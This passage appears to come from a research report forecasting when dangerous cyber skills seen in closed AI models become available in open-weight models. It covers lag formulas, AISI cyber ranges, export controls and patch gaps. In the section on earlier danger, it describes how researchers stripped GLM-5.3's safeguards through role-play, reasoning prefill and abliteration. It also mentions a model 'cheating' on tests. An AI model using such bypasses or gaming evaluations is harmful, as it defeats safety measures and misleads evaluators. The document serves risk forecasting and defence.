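Losing Moonshot would have lengthened the lag more. Without Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in Epoch's table on 28 May 2026 would have been GLM-5.1, assuming Z.ai had posted its weights, and the lag would have been 9.7 months instead of 6.3. The true difference is probably smaller, because the table has no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

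Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a developer holding back weights because of a dangerous skill. During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners controlled access. It posted the weights on 28 August 2026, according to *GLM-5.3* on the German site KIberblick. Z.ai now requires a security review of some large hosting companies that sell access to the model, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026). The requirement does not affect people who run private copies.

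There is no sign that Z.ai removed any cyber skill during those two weeks. The model's page, posted with the weights, still lists 84.5% on CyberGym, the score Z.ai announced on 14 August. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

A developer could still try to remove a dangerous skill before releasing the weights, or avoid developing it. The lag on hacking or biology would then grow while the lag on general benchmarks stayed the same. In OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss, halving some of the biology data made no visible difference, which suggests that mild measures don't work. Leaving out post-training on exploits would probably do more, since much of GLM-5.3's skill came from it, but someone else with enough compute could add that training later.

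A short safety delay lengthens the lag by a fixed number of days, which a forecaster can add to the estimate. If a company instead stops posting weights, the lag changes abruptly, by an amount that depends on how far the company's best model was ahead of the next open-weight one.

### Government limits on releasing weights

Most leading open-weight models come from China, so the Chinese government's rules matter most. In the weeks before 8 July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Transpacifica notes that the talks covered both open and closed models, and that any limits might apply only to future ones. Later in July, President Xi Jinping called in one speech for more openness in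 AI and for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

On 16 October China's commerce ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 technologies that would be banned from export and 26 that would need a licence. Exporters had to start registering immediately, before the rules were final, and had to include exports already under way.

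Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists the thresholds for large models as 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. The compute threshold is about ten times Epoch's estimate of the training compute for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it would cover few open-weight models soon. The other two would cover the leading open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says that Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters and that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion. The two accounts differ on whether the controls would cover a model of that size only if it was also trained on "important data", data whose leak could harm national security or the economy.

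The draft would exempt open-source technology that is already public and give other open-source exports a streamlined procedure, such as automatic licensing. If licences are automatic, the rules may lengthen the lag by little more than the time the paperwork takes. Moonshot posted Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 19 days after registration became compulsory, so the draft had not stopped the leading releases. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could stop them if it chose to.

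Export controls could lengthen the lag on cyber skill without changing the lag on general ability. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that China's draft rules would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model like GLM-5.3 can do both, so the effect on the lag would depend on whether regulators applied the rules to such models.

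The United States could also regulate open models, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to do so. American rules would bind American developers directly, but they couldn't stop a Chinese company from posting weights on a server outside the United States.

If Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models altogether, people could still use the existing ones, but the lag would grow by a day every day until another country released a better one. On 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was almost twice as far behind the closed frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American open-weight developers stayed that far behind, the lag would settle at about six months instead of three. This estimate is based on two models on a single day, and it would be too high if a ban on Chinese models encouraged American companies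 to release more open-weight models.

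## Forecasting when a capability becomes downloadable

To forecast when people will first be able to download a model with a given dangerous skill, take the date on which a closed model first showed the skill and add a lag from past models. The sum is easy. Almost all the judgement goes into defining the skill and choosing the lag:

1. Describe the capability as a test result: which test, what score, how many attempts and what token budget.
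2. Find the earliest date on which a closed model reached that result.
3. Choose a lag that researchers measured on similar tasks and counted between the same kinds of dates.
4. Add both ends of the lag's range to the closed model's date.
5. Widen the range to allow for the ways a lag can mislead, and set aside some probability that no able developer posts the weights.

The first step rules out ambiguous targets such as "Mythos-level hacking". According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack, "The Last Ones", in three of ten runs, while the version that Anthropic's partners received finished it in six. An open-weight model could match the first result but fall well short of the second.

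If the threshold is a single success, the date a model crosses it also depends on how many runs the testers do. A model that succeeds in 5% of its runs has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and a 92% chance in fifty. A success rate is a better threshold, provided there are enough runs to estimate it.

### Three formulas

The simplest formula keeps the lag constant in months:

open date = closed date + L

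The closed date is the day a closed model first reached the threshold, and L is the lag. A second formula keeps the capability gap constant in points:

open date = closed date + G / v

If the best open-weight model always scores G points below the closed frontier, it reaches a score S when the closed frontier reaches S + G. If the closed frontier gains v points per month, that happens G / v months after the closed frontier reached S.

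A third formula ignores closed models and extends the trend of the open-weight ones:

open date = t₀ + (S − O₀) / w

O₀ and C₀ are the best open-weight and closed scores on a starting date t₀, and w and v are the speeds at which those scores rise. The lag at score S is (S − O₀) / w − (S − C₀) / v, so each extra point on the threshold adds 1/w − 1/v to the lag. If closed models gain 15 points a year and open-weight models gain 12, each point adds 0.2 months, and raising the threshold by 15 points lengthens the lag by three months.

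The formulas all give the same date when both frontiers rise at the same steady speed. They give different dates when the speed changes, because faster closed progress shortens the wait under a constant gap but not under a constant lag. If closed progress stopped, the constant-gap formula would never give a date, which is hard to believe because open-weight developers would keep working.

GPT-5's score of 150 on ECI gives a small test of the three. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and the first open-weight model above 150 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table was Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026. These are the dates the formulas would have produced with the lag and gap that Epoch reported in October 2025:

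| Formula | Inputs | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | 3 months | 7 November 2025 | 5.4 months early |
| Constant gap | 7 points, at 15 points a year | 24 January 2026 | 2.8 months early |
| Separate trend | 21.9 points a year, from DeepSeek-V3 to the July version of Qwen3-235B | 3 October 2025 | 6.5 months early |

The third row uses scores from the later table, including one Epoch had not yet calculated in October 2025, so it tests the formulas, not anyone's actual forecast. All three dates were too early. The separate trend did worst because it extended a burst of progress that included DeepSeek-R1. The estimated speed of progress also depends heavily on where the trend begins. Open-weight models gained 14 points a year when measured from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2.6, 10.5 when measured from the May version of R1, and 7.9 from the July version of Qwen3-235B.

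The constant-gap forecast was the most accurate here, but it needs a common scale with a known rate of progress, and few tests of dangerous skills have one. The constant-lag forecast needs only dates, so it's the sensible default. Its error here came mostly from using Epoch's three-month lag, which counted statistical ties as catching up. A forecast for a fixed threshold should start from how long open models took to reach fixed scores in the past, such as the average of 7.2 months for the closed records set from December 2024 to October 2025. The range still needs to be wide, since open models took 8.4 months to reach GPT-5's score.

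### The chance that nobody posts the weights

A lag can only come from skills that open-weight models did eventually reach, so adding one to a date takes for granted that somebody will post the weights. A forecast can handle this with one extra number:

P(downloadable by date T) = p × F(T − closed date)

F(x) is the probability that an able developer catches up within x months, and p is the probability that at least one such developer releases the model. F(x) never exceeds 100%, so the forecast never exceeds p, however far ahead the date is.

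Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers could build a model with the skill and that each has a 70% chance of posting the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one posts them is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. But most of the likely developers are Chinese, and a single export rule could stop them all. If there is a 10% chance of such a rule, the overall chance falls to 0.9 × 97%, or about 88%. This shared risk matters much more than the number of developers, since adding a fourth would raise the chance by less than two points, to just over 89%.

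A short safety delay belongs in F, because it moves the date without changing whether the release happens. A developer's decision to keep its best models closed belongs in p. Developers may become more likely to do this as the skill becomes more dangerous, so an estimate of p from past releases of weaker models is probably a little high.

The formula also shows how to revise a forecast when a date passes without a release. If p is 88% and F reaches 60% after eight months, the chance of a release within those eight months is 53%. If none has come by then, the probability that one ever will falls from 88% to about 75%. The lack of a release is some evidence of slower progress and some evidence that developers have stopped publishing.

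### A test on Mythos Preview and "The Last Ones"

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". The easiest threshold to set from this is one complete run in ten, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months to the April date gives a forecast of 7 August to 7 November 2026 for an open-weight model to reach that threshold. CAISI's general lag of eight months gives 7 December.

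At least one official has made a similar forecast in public. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said on 4 June 2026 that open models might be only five to seven months behind. He expected them to catch up within months with Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. A lag of five to seven months from 7 April would end between 7 September and 7 November. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave no date for open-weight models. The Decoder quotes him as expecting Mythos to "look quite dumb" within a year next to newer models, and he warned that other providers could release openly available models as capable as Mythos.

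An open-weight model crossed the threshold before any of these ranges began. UK AISI and CAISI had seen Kimi K3 complete the attack once in ten runs, and Moonshot posted the weights on 27 July, 111 days (3.6 months) after 7 April. The release came 11 days before the start of AISI's range, eight weeks before its midpoint, and more than four months before the eight-month date.

However, K3 had not matched Mythos Preview in any stronger sense. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* gives the average number of steps that Mythos Preview completed in AISI's first test. K3 did worse on that measure, and other thresholds from Mythos Preview give other answers:

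| Threshold | Mythos Preview | Best published open-weight result | Crossed by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete run in ten | 3 of 10 | Kimi K3, 1 of 10 | Yes, on 27 July |
| Average steps out of 32 | 22 | Kimi K3, 17 | No published result |
| Complete runs, partners' version | 6 of 10 | Kimi K3, 1 of 10 | No published result |
| ExploitBench score | 57.2% | GLM-5.3, 54.4% | Too close to tell |

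CAISI ran ExploitBench on Mythos Preview and Z.ai ran it on its own model, so the 2.8-point gap between the models' scores could disappear if both were tested with the same set-up.

Ten runs are also too few to distinguish K3 from the early version of Mythos Preview by completions alone. A model with a true success rate of 30% would complete at most one of ten runs about 15% of the time. The five-step difference in the averages is better evidence that K3 was weaker.

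Neither institute appears to have published a later open-weight result on this range. Z.ai posted GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, and Moonshot posted Kimi K3.1 Pro's on 4 November. Either model could have reached three runs in ten without anyone reporting it. The forecast for the stricter thresholds is therefore unresolved, even though the end of AISI's time range has passed.

A forecaster's score for this case depends on the wording of the question. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. An 80% forecast that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview on the range by 7 November scores 0.04 if one completion counts, but 0.64 if the question required three in ten and no open-weight model had managed it.

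AISI had warned that its estimate was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its comparisons matched open-weight models with closed ones from February 2026 or earlier, before those jumps. A forecaster could take the warning into account by adding a term for the jump:

open date = closed date + L + J

J is how many months ahead of its trend the closed model was. This assumes that open-weight models stay on their old trend and get no extra help from the breakthrough. Epoch AI estimates that the partners' version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, which moves the forecast for matching it to between March and June 2027.

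Kimi K3 reached the one-completion threshold more than seven months earlier than that forecast, so the correction made the forecast less accurate for that threshold. The correction may still prove right for the reliability of the partners' version, which no open-weight model is known to have matched. Finishing an attack once in ten tries is much easier than finishing it most of the time, and open-weight models can do the former while still on their old trend. A forecast for a threshold above the previous closed frontier should therefore use a range from no jump to a full jump.

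### Zero Energy

AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted route to compromise. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

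The range simulates a company that does sensitive research. Its Windows computers and accounts are split across three separate networks, for corporate work, management, and research. Defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software on each computer that blocks suspicious activity. A model starts with a machine with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no passwords. It has to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account, which would give it control of that network.

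| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

A usable threshold would be solving the range in at least 6 of 12 runs, from the same starting position and with refusals removed. The lag is counted from early September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper but doesn't change that date. AISI's lag of four to seven months gives a forecast of early January to early April 2027, and an eight-month lag gives early May.

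The NCSC has also published a forecast. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that AISI's reporting suggests a lag of four to six months, so Astra-comparable cyber skills "will likely become available in open models during 2027". Counting from early September 2026, that lag would end between January and March 2027, but his forecast allows for any date up to 31 December, almost 16 months after Astra. The wider window is sensible because estimates based on a single lag have often been wrong.

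A distribution makes that room explicit. The values of F below are judgements based on the published lags, and p is 88%, as in the invented example.

| Date | Months after GPT-6 Astra | Chance an able developer has caught up (F) | Chance the capability is downloadable (p × F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January 2027 | 4 | 10% | 9% |
| Early March 2027 | 6 | 35% | 31% |
| Early May 2027 | 8 | 60% | 53% |
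| Early September 2027 | 12 | 80% | 70% |
| Early January 2028 | 16 | 90% | 79% |

The low starting value allows for a release as early as Kimi K3's, but Zero Energy is a much harder test and the threshold requires repeated success. The middle value is based on Barry's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag on Epoch's cyber index and the lags of about seven months on AISI's older range. The long tail allows for a jump like Mythos Preview's.

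Results from the security company Irregular support giving some probability to a lag longer than seven months. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models began a similar progression with GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, 8.5 months before GLM-5.3's weights. The lag is at most 8.5 months, because GPT-5.2 may have completed fewer scenarios than GLM-5.3.

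With these numbers, there is about a 50% chance that the capability will be downloadable by late April 2027 and about an 80% chance that it will be by the end of 2027. Halving the gap between p and 100% would raise the end-of-year chance to about 85%. The choice of F affects the forecast more than the choice of p for the next six months, after which p matters more.

### Which version of the range counts

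Zero Energy's faults affect both the forecast and the interpretation of the result. A router error let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI calls the starting position "assumed compromise". The researchers also turned off some Windows protections that isolate passwords from the rest of the system, because those protections didn't work well in the simulation. The range's software updates date from before September 2026, and no security staff or AI defenders responded to the attack.

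AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. An open-weight model in 2027 will probably take a different test from the one Astra passed, and it could fail the new version from the outside even if it would have passed the old one. The forecast should name the version it uses. A forecaster who switches to the new version also needs a new date for when a closed model first passes, and nobody yet knows which model that will be.

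The old version may also get easier with time, because AISI has published a technical report on how the Astra models solved it, and later models may have that report in their training data. Irregular found a related problem when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models use memorised code too, but an open-weight model released after the solution is public has an advantage that the first closed model didn't have. It could cross the threshold early without the skill that the test is supposed to measure.

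### When no closed model has the skill yet

AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack Zero Energy, a range it had spent five months on, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The error concerned closed models, whose cyber skills had already been doubling faster than AISI estimated.

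Anyone who forecasts open-weight access to a skill that closed models lack has to estimate the closed date as well as the lag. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, their typical sizes combine as

total error = √(a² + b²)

If the typical error is six months for the date a closed model passes the test and two months for the lag, the combined error is 6.3 months. Almost all of it comes from the uncertain date, so more research on the lag would hardly improve the forecast. Once a closed model has passed the test, only the two-month error remains. The lag is most useful in the weeks after that, when defenders also have the most time left to act on the forecast.

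### A cross-check on general ability

ECI offers a rough check on the Zero Energy dates. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April, so open-weight models had 15.4 points to go. The third formula gives these dates for reaching 167:

| Starting model | Speed in points a year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 15 | End of April 2027 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14 | Late May 2027 |
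| Kimi K2.6 | 10.5 | Early October 2027 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.9 | Early April 2028 |
| Kimi K3, estimated at 156–158 | 15 | March or April 2027 |

The first two rows assume that open-weight models keep pace with closed ones, and the next two use the slower speeds at which open-weight models have improved since mid-2025. The estimate for Kimi K3 comes from scaling01's preliminary calculation that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on ECI. That puts it level with closed models from February or early March 2026, which score about 156 to 158 in Epoch's May table. Starting from a newer model barely changes the date, which is mildly reassuring, although both rows assume the same speed.

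The constant-gap formula gives a slightly earlier date of mid-March 2027, because covering eight points at 15 points a year takes 6.4 months. Using Epoch's interval of seven to 11 points, with speeds of 14 to 15 points a year, gives a range from late February to mid-June.

Astra's 167 and Kimi K2.6's 151.6 come from different editions of the index. If Kimi K2.6's score changed by 5.8 points, as Kimi K2's did between two earlier editions, the forecast would move by about 4.6 months, more than the width of AISI's range.

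Evidence from another index points to a much earlier date. In November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about as high as Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and Epoch gives Fable 5.1 an ECI of 166, one point below Astra. If Kimi K3.1 Pro did equally well on ECI, open-weight models would have almost matched Astra's general ability two months after Astra's release. But it may do less well on ECI, since Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier on an Artificial Analysis index than on ECI. An ECI score for Kimi K3.1 Pro would improve this check more than any other single number.

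A high score on general tests would not show when an open-weight model can solve Zero Energy. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 came close to the frontier on general tests but scored less than half as much as the leading American models on ExploitBench. If Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same profile, the catch-up date could fall before the end of 2026 on general tests and well into 2027 on cyber tests. Lags measured on cyber tests deserve more weight in this forecast, and the general index is useful only for checking whether the result is wildly out of line.

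### How forecasts go wrong

The table applies some common mistakes to Zero Energy, using a lag of seven months from early September 2026 as the reference.

| Mistake | Example | Effect on the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the lag from easy tasks | GLM-5.2's four months on short tasks | 3 months too early |
| Using an average that hides long waits | Epoch's three months from October 2025 | 4 months too early |
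| Starting from the wrong date | AISI's report on 1 December | 3 months too late |
| Ignoring a jump at the frontier | Astra as far ahead of trend as Mythos Preview | Up to 7 months too early |

Two mistakes in a forecast can cancel out. Counting four months from the December report gives 1 April 2027, almost exactly the date reached by counting seven months from September. Because the date looks reasonable, nobody notices that the starting point and the lag are both wrong, and the next forecast made the same way may be off by months. The best protection is to check the method on several past cases, because the errors are unlikely to cancel in all of them.

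The jump is the hardest of these to correct, because its size is rarely clear when the forecast is due. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, and the next generation, Astra, solved every completed run. These results place the range's difficulty somewhere between the two models, but don't show how far Astra is above it. If Astra barely solved the range, an open-weight model would have to be about as good to solve it too, and the wait would be the full lag behind Astra. If Astra could have solved something far harder, a much weaker open-weight model could solve the range, and the wait would be shorter. The lag at a pass-or-fail threshold can therefore be much shorter than the lag behind the model that first passed it.

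Pass-or-fail results also give no warning before the threshold. Open-weight models could go from failing every run in one release to solving every run in the next, as OpenAI's models did. Partial measures, such as the number of machines a model controls when it gets stuck, would let forecasters update their estimates between releases. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps in June and Kimi K3 averaged 17 in July, which was at least some sign that a complete run was getting close.

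The last common failure is that nobody runs the test. AISI expects to try Zero Energy on models from other laboratories, but it has announced no schedule for open-weight ones, and a full set of 12 runs takes days of computing per model. A capability becomes downloadable when the weights are released, whether or not anyone has measured it. If evaluators test only some open-weight models, the first published success can come weeks or months after the release that first had the capability, and a forecaster who scores forecasts by published results will overestimate the lag.

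## What a matching score means for real attacks and for defenders

A forecast like the one for Zero Energy predicts the day an open-weight model will match a closed model's score. For the model to cause harm, someone has to run it against a real target and succeed before the owner fixes the flaw, which can take months. The model can also be dangerous before its published score matches, because testers may not have seen the best it can do.

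### Reasons the danger may come sooner

AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, but it did not adapt its tests to those models. An attacker who relies on one model has a strong reason to do that work, which researchers call elicitation. Much of it goes into the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and controls what it tries next.

Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, measured how much the harness matters for Hacktron, a security company. They had models search the code of Fider, a small open-source app for collecting user feedback, for 15 flaws that its maintainers had since fixed. These are the weighted scores:

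| Model | In the developer's own coding program | In Hacktron's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Not tested | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | Not tested | 60% |

Hacktron's harness added 40 points to GPT-5.5's score, twice the model's lead over DeepSeek V4 when both used that harness. A better harness may not shorten the lag, but it does make open-weight models dangerous sooner, because an attacker who has one can get more out of a downloadable model than a tester using a plain harness. The test covers one small app, and Hacktron sells the harness. *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* (Iozzo, May 2026) reports a similar result, in which open-weight models trailed Claude Opus on harder code and a good harness closed most of the difference.

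Safeguards barely slowed AISI's testers, and Anthropic's researchers easily got past GLM-5.3's. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that they succeeded 64% of the time by asking the model to play a hostile agent, and 92% of the time by writing the start of its reasoning for it. They also cut its refusal rate to 6% by editing its weights to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration. The model could still do most of its normal tasks afterwards, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

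Low running costs help attackers too. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two known flaws, including one in Chrome. GLM-5.3-Flash combined the flaws into an exploit in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention.

### Reasons it may come later

Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3, and Tom's Hardware points out that the full GLM-5.3 also needs enormous computing power. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash lowers this barrier. *a year to fix security*, a programmer's blog post on jyn.dev, argues that almost anyone with some savings could run it day and night. Hardware probably delays amateurs who want the strongest models, but not criminal groups that can afford to rent machines.

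Simulated networks are also easier to attack than real ones. AISI says its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts, except that Zero Energy has defensive software. A model that finishes such a range might set off enough alerts on a real network for a security team to catch it early in the attack.

Real targets also differ from one another, so an attack that works on one may need skilled changes to work on the next. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* tests whether models can make such changes, using a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation announced the flaws on 21 October 2026. Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for one server and asked them to adapt it to a different server that they could reach only over the web.

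| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Solved | 3.5 hours | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved | 6.2 hours | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Worked locally, failed on the target | Over 20 hours | $26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Failed at the first step | Over 18 hours | $120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Failed at the first step | Over 20 hours | $4 |

GLM-5.3 failed on this target even though it nearly equals Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. In Anthropic's tests it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. The two results are compatible because Mythos 5.1 is newer than Mythos Preview. But someone who used the ExploitBench match to date when the danger arrived would have expected too much of GLM-5.3 here. Hacktron reports only one result per model, though, and GLM-5.3 could have made several more attempts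 for the price of Mythos 5.1's one.

Attackers also need time to switch to a new model and build it into their work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists the time sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate model among the quantities nobody has measured. This time could be short for those who already automate their attacks.

### Firefox and the patch gap

Open-source projects often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. During this period, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to work out what the flaw was.

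Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 used this gap to build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords. A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that the releases date from 17 September to 26 October and that the model took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack.

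The result has limits. Each attack also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. The approach failed on Chrome after about $100,000 of spending. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

The implications for patching are still serious, because the time it takes to build an exploit used to protect users. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or longer to exploit. Anthropic's own study, from June 2026, found that Mythos Preview could build its first Firefox exploit within an hour of a fix becoming public, 18 days before the corrected version shipped. Users are exposed for roughly

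patch gap − time to build the exploit

With an 18-day gap, users are not exposed to an exploit that takes a month to build. They are exposed for 16 days if building it takes two days, and for almost the full 18 if it takes an hour. Once a model can build the exploit in two days, a better model adds at most two more days of exposure, while shipping the update a week earlier removes seven. Firefox is a favourable case, since it updates itself and Mozilla recently moved its minor updates from monthly to weekly. The gap is much longer for software that an administrator has to update.

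Some attackers already watch for fixes. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes fixing a flaw in a web library for the OCaml language. Probes for that exact flaw appeared in his server's logs minutes after he posted the fix for review. He doesn't know which model the attackers used, if any, but his own AI agents could find the exploit from a rough description of the problem. Developers can keep the code for a fix private until the update is ready to ship, though that is hard for projects that do all their work in public.

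### Whom withholding delays

Commey built a mathematical model of whether a developer should withhold an AI model's weights. It distinguishes three dates that forecasts often merge: when an open-weight model matches a closed one, when a particular group can use an adequate substitute, and when that group has deployed an attack or a defence.

The model has three groups: sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers who act only if access is easy, and a large population of defenders. It makes these assumptions:

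- Under restriction, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. The chance of finding one is constant over time, and one group's success doesn't affect the other's.
- A group either has an adequate substitute or has nothing.
- Sophisticated attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but the safeguards still deter some opportunists.
- Society's welfare is the benefits of access minus the harm, with later years counting for less, minus a one-off cost because nobody can recall released weights.
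- The developer keeps to the policy it announces.

If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release raises the group's chance of having the capability at that date by the same amount. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so without release they would wait about 13 and 17 months on average. After one year, release would add 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. It would add nearly 100 for opportunists, who have almost no other route.

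Withholding therefore gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. That isn't enough to justify release, because opportunists may do more harm than the extra defenders prevent. The paper compares four policies:

| Policy | Welfare at the illustrative values | Share of 2,048 parameter sets in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Access only through the developer | −1.459 | 18.3% |
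| Early access for chosen defenders, then public weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Public weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Public weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Access only through the developer is best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. The benefits assigned to each policy matter at least as much as how fast attackers find substitutes. The main lesson is that no release policy is best in general, and that anyone making a claim about delay has to say who is delayed.

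Commey's model treats attackers' and defenders' waits for an equally capable AI model as independent. This assumption fits open-weight releases badly, because when a rival developer posts such a model, both groups get it on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the assumption rules out common shocks like this.

The formula for a head start is more useful. If defenders finish deploying protection at a rate of μ per year, and public release comes after τ years, the chance that a typical defender finishes before attackers have the capability is

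μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey sets μ at 2.5, which means deployment takes 4.8 months on average. Substituting published lags for τ gives a rough estimate of the preparation window, the time from a capability appearing in a closed model to it appearing in an open-weight one. This estimate assumes that attackers can use an open-weight model on the day it is released.

| Length of head start | Attackers have no other route | Attackers also find substitutes at 0.95 a year |
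|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, as with GLM-5.3 | 9% | 9% |
| Four months | 57% | 50% |
| Seven months | 77% | 63% |

The last column is a little pessimistic because Commey's attacker rate already includes releases by rival developers. Doubling the speed of deployment raises the column's figure for a four-month lag from 50% to 72%, a bigger increase than three extra months of lag would give. Defenders can often control how fast they deploy, but not the lag.

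### What defenders did with the window

AISI argues that the lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models a short time to act before others have the same skills without the safeguards. The NCSC, which expects open models to reach skills like GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, has encouraged organisations to get basic security right and to use AI to defend themselves.

Mozilla shows what a prepared organisation can do. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, so the monthly rate rose roughly 14-fold. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits the developers' better methods for directing the models. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that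 "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Yet GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox releases from five and six months later. Mozilla's work probably made undisclosed flaws scarcer, which matters because Epoch's attacks needed one. But finding flaws early doesn't close the patch gap, and each published fix may give attackers a clue, so defenders also have to use the window to close that gap.

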